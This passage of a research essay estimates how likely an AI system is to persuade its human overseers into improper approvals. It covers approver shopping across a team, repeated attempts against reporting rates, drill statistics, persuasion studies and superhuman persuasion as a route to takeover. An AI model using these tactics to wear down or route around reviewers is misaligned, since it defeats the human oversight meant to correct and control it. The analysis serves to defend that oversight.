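At a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both overseers give way is about 1.3 percent, eight times as high as with independent decisions. Nearly all of this comes from requests on which the overseers react to the same thing. Once one has given way, the other does about a third of the time, instead of one time in 25. Nobody has measured this correlation for people who oversee AI. Making the second approver start from the logs should lower it.

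These figures also assume that the employer picks the two approvers. If the AI system can take its request to anyone on a team of 25 until two people agree, the rule is much weaker. If each person decides independently, there is a 36 percent chance that nobody agrees and a 38 percent chance that exactly one person does, which leaves a 26 percent chance that the system gets both approvals. An employer can easily prevent this by assigning the approvers for each request and treating a refusal by either one as final.

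### When overseers report attempts

The estimate so far assumes that each overseer receives one attempt. But an AI system could keep trying until it succeeds or someone reports it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, overseers report a fraction q of the failed attempts, and any report ends the campaign.

Out of 1,000 attempts with s at 4 percent, 40 succeed and 960 fail. If overseers report half of the failures, 480 attempts end in a report. The other 480 change nothing, because the system just tries again. Only 520 attempts settle the matter, and 40 of those, about 8 percent, are successes. In general, the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds is the chance of success divided by the chance that an attempt ends the campaign either way:

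s / (s + (1 − s)q)

If overseers report only 5 percent of failed attempts, the chance of eventual success is 45 percent. Making overseers twice as hard to persuade would lower that chance to 29 percent, while raising the reporting rate to 50 percent instead would lower it to 8 percent.

A reporting rate of 50 percent may be hard to reach. Employees in the Zurich phishing study reported about 9 percent of the imitation emails, and at that rate the formula gives a 32 percent chance of eventual success. Phishing emails are at least recognisable once noticed, but an overseer who turns down an improper request from an AI system may take it for an ordinary mistake and see nothing to report. In the trial that used an animated dog as a warning, 80 percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

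A report also has to lead to action. If the security team follows up only half of the reports, the effective value of q falls by half, and the 8 percent chance rises to 14 percent. But a team that suspended the system after every report would often do so needlessly.

The formula treats every attempt alike, but the system might learn from each refusal, and overseers might grow warier. Trust can also change between attempts. Costello and colleagues found that people an AI had misled about a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI afterward than people it had talked out of one. If overseers reacted the same way, a successful deception could make the next one easier.

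### What a run of refusals proves

An employer might try to measure p by having an AI system argue for improper approvals in drills. Even if every overseer refuses, p could still be above zero, just as a drug trial can miss a rare side effect. Drug-safety researchers handle this with the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces back to 1975 in the medical literature. Under this rule, if something never happens in N independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/N.

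The rule comes from the chance of N refusals in a row, which is (1 − p)^N. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, because a higher rate would make N straight refusals very unlikely. When p is small, that value is about 3/N. The approximation works for samples above about 30, and the table uses the exact figures. Its last column shows the risk to a team of 25 if the true rate equalled the upper bound and any one member could approve alone.

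| Refusals in a row | Upper bound on each person's rate | Chance that at least one of 25 gives way at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 92 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 53 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent | 22 percent |
| 1,500 | 0.2 percent | 5 percent |

The software maintainer who refused an AI agent's harmful code in July 2026 belongs in the top row. That one refusal is compatible with almost any rate of successful manipulation. Even ten refusals would be weak evidence of safety, since overseers who give way 4 percent of the time would still refuse ten times in a row about two times in three.

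The upper bound is not a best guess, so an employer with other reasons to think the rate is low can take them into account. An employer can also accept less certainty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the calculation for small studies that works at other confidence levels. At 80 percent confidence, ten refusals rule out rates above 15 percent instead of 26, but a 15 percent rate would still be far too high where an approval could do lasting damage.

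*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to overseers. Outside a drill, a company may count an approval as sound because nobody noticed that it was improper. Monthly drills with a team of 25 would produce 300 trials in a year, but they would test the same people repeatedly, and those people would soon learn to recognize a drill. The bound also covers only the AI model and the kind of request used in the drill, so a newer model would need new trials.

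### Does the human record carry over?

These formulas all need a success rate, and whether the human cases can supply one for an AI persuader is disputed.

An AI system doesn't hold its overseers in custody, and their employer can store every message it sends and have another person or model read them. A recruiter can work on someone over dinner without leaving such a record. These differences give sceptics some grounds for doubting the risk, but records only help if someone recognises the manipulation in them. The complaints that wore down the XZ Utils maintainer appeared on a public mailing list, and nobody exposed the plot for almost two years.

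One reason for concern is that an AI system can return to a subject for months without getting bored or giving itself away through irritation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something close to this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

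Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

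This is the best evidence so far against the idea that an AI could slowly and invisibly change people's views, but it is less reassuring about overseers. Economic policy may seldom come up when people use a chatbot, but a reviewer deals with an AI system's own work all day. An overseer also has to read the system's case for a request, which makes her situation more like that of the people who had the open conversation. They had used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks before an AI argued with them, much as a reviewer might work with a helpful system for months before it requests something it shouldn't have. The design doesn't show whether those eight weeks made them easier to persuade, because everyone who had the open conversation had used the chatbot first.

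The two sides also imagine different kinds of persuader. Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", partly because participants probably don't hold their views strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reason to believe an advanced AI, so a salesman is the wrong comparison. The main question, it argues, is whether people will notice when the AI tells them something wrong. If so, overseers would normally work under much the same conditions that Tadepalli says make persuasion easy.

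An AI system may also have a great deal of information about its overseer. So far, personal information seems to help persuasion less than many people expected. Simon notes that in a large experiment on political persuasion, tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. But an overseer's AI system may have a different kind of information, such as which tests she usually skips, which deadline worries her and which part of the code she has never understood. No experiment on voters has tested how much that helps.

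### Is there a ceiling?

An AI might persuade better than any human, so even perfect data on human persuaders could understate the risk. Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Forethought, December 2026) argues that AI is reasonably likely to become more persuasive than the best humans in the near future, and that persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable ways AI could take over. Even without a takeover, people might come to believe false things that make them worse at managing advanced AI, or settle on preferences they would have rejected after better reflection. Linch therefore wants much more work on countermeasures.

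Linch's idea of superhuman persuasion is a system substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai. The term doesn't mean hypnosis or a sentence that nobody can resist. It does cover influence that nobody planned, such as flattery a model has picked up in training. Unplanned influence matters for oversight because an approval is a clear yes or no that can serve as a training reward. A developer that rewarded a model whenever reviewers accepted its work might unintentionally train it to persuade them.

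Binder (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from honest persuasion alone. *Persuasion as Market Making* compares a persuader to a dealer in a financial market, who profits from trades that also suit the buyers and sellers. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI could be far better than any person at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, so Binder thinks honest persuasion sets a minimum for its persuasive ability, and that this minimum could be superhuman.

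Maria, the invented code reviewer, faced an offer of this kind. Signing alone did help the customers, but the payments company lost a safeguard. Binder's argument is therefore more worrying for oversight than it first seems, but it applies only where an improper approval is good for the overseer. An employer can make such cases rarer, for example by never blaming a reviewer for delays caused by following the rules.

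There are also reasons to doubt that AI will soon be more persuasive than the best humans. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even a modest advantage over human persuaders could be dangerous, but its author has since become somewhat more sceptical that AI will get one soon. Persuading others has long helped people survive and have children, so evolution may already have made humans very good at it. It presumably also made them good at resisting persuasion by other humans. Neither point is enough to predict the effect of a persuader that can write 300 words in a second and talk to everyone on a team at once.

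Adoption rates are another reason for doubt. Linch observes that industries built on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other white-collar industries do, whereas software engineers, whose work AI often does at a professional level, use it far more. If AI were already excellent at selling, sales departments should have noticed and adopted it more widely. Tadepalli suspects more generally that AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers may not extend to vaguer ones, and cites the gap between persuasion experiments and elections as evidence.

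Linch has moved a little toward the sceptics on timing. After new reports that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch added a note to the December article saying that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. This is little comfort, because automated research could produce better persuaders soon afterward. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) report a survey of eight experts by the research organisation FAR.AI. The experts were asked how much persuasion by a scheming AI would raise the chance of a dangerous decision in five imagined scenarios. Their average answers were around 20 to 30 percentage points, with individual answers from under 5 to over 30.

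The human cases can't show the upper limit of what a future system could do. They are more useful for comparing how hard different outcomes are to achieve. Things like friends, second thoughts and time made it harder to convert someone than to get a single signature, and they will still be there when the persuader is an AI.

### Limits for each outcome

**Lasting conversion.** The human record is most reassuring about this risk. Conversion was very rare among American prisoners in Korea, and the 4 percent who converted through the London workshops had volunteered to hear the message. Most of the change that AI produced in the contest with champion debaters also faded within months. Four percent over two years therefore looks like a cautious upper estimate of the chance that one of today's systems would convert a working overseer, though it is a judgement and not a statistical bound. It would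 not hold for a much more persuasive system, or perhaps for an overseer who had become deeply attached to a system. Even a low individual rate can leave a large team exposed. If each of 25 overseers had an independent 1 percent chance of conversion, there would be a 22 percent chance of at least one convert.

Continued cooperation can't be more common than giving way once, whoever the persuader is. The best available figure for it is the 15 percent of returned soldiers who cooperated seriously with their captors. An AI system lacks the captors' power, but it also doesn't provoke the hatred that helped some prisoners resist, so the rate among overseers could be higher than 15 percent.

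Repetition helps the defenders, because each improper approval gives someone another chance to notice a problem. If each one has a 10 percent chance of detection, all 20 in a series go unnoticed 12 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, all 20 go unnoticed 82 percent of the time. John Walker sold Navy codes for about 20 years before he was caught, so an employer shouldn't assume that detection is likely without testing it.

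The record gives no useful upper limit on the chance that an overseer can be persuaded to commit one improper act. Nearly all the nurses in Hofling's study set out to obey a stranger on the telephone, and an AI system could recreate most of the conditions that made this possible. The figures do suggest a rough minimum for requests that look routine. Crude imitation emails got staff in the Zurich study to do something dangerous about 4 percent of the time, and an AI system that knows the overseer's work should be able to write something more convincing. Assuming a lower rate would be rash until an employer has tested its own overseers. At 4 percent, if any one of 25 people can grant a request, asking each of them once is more likely than not to succeed.
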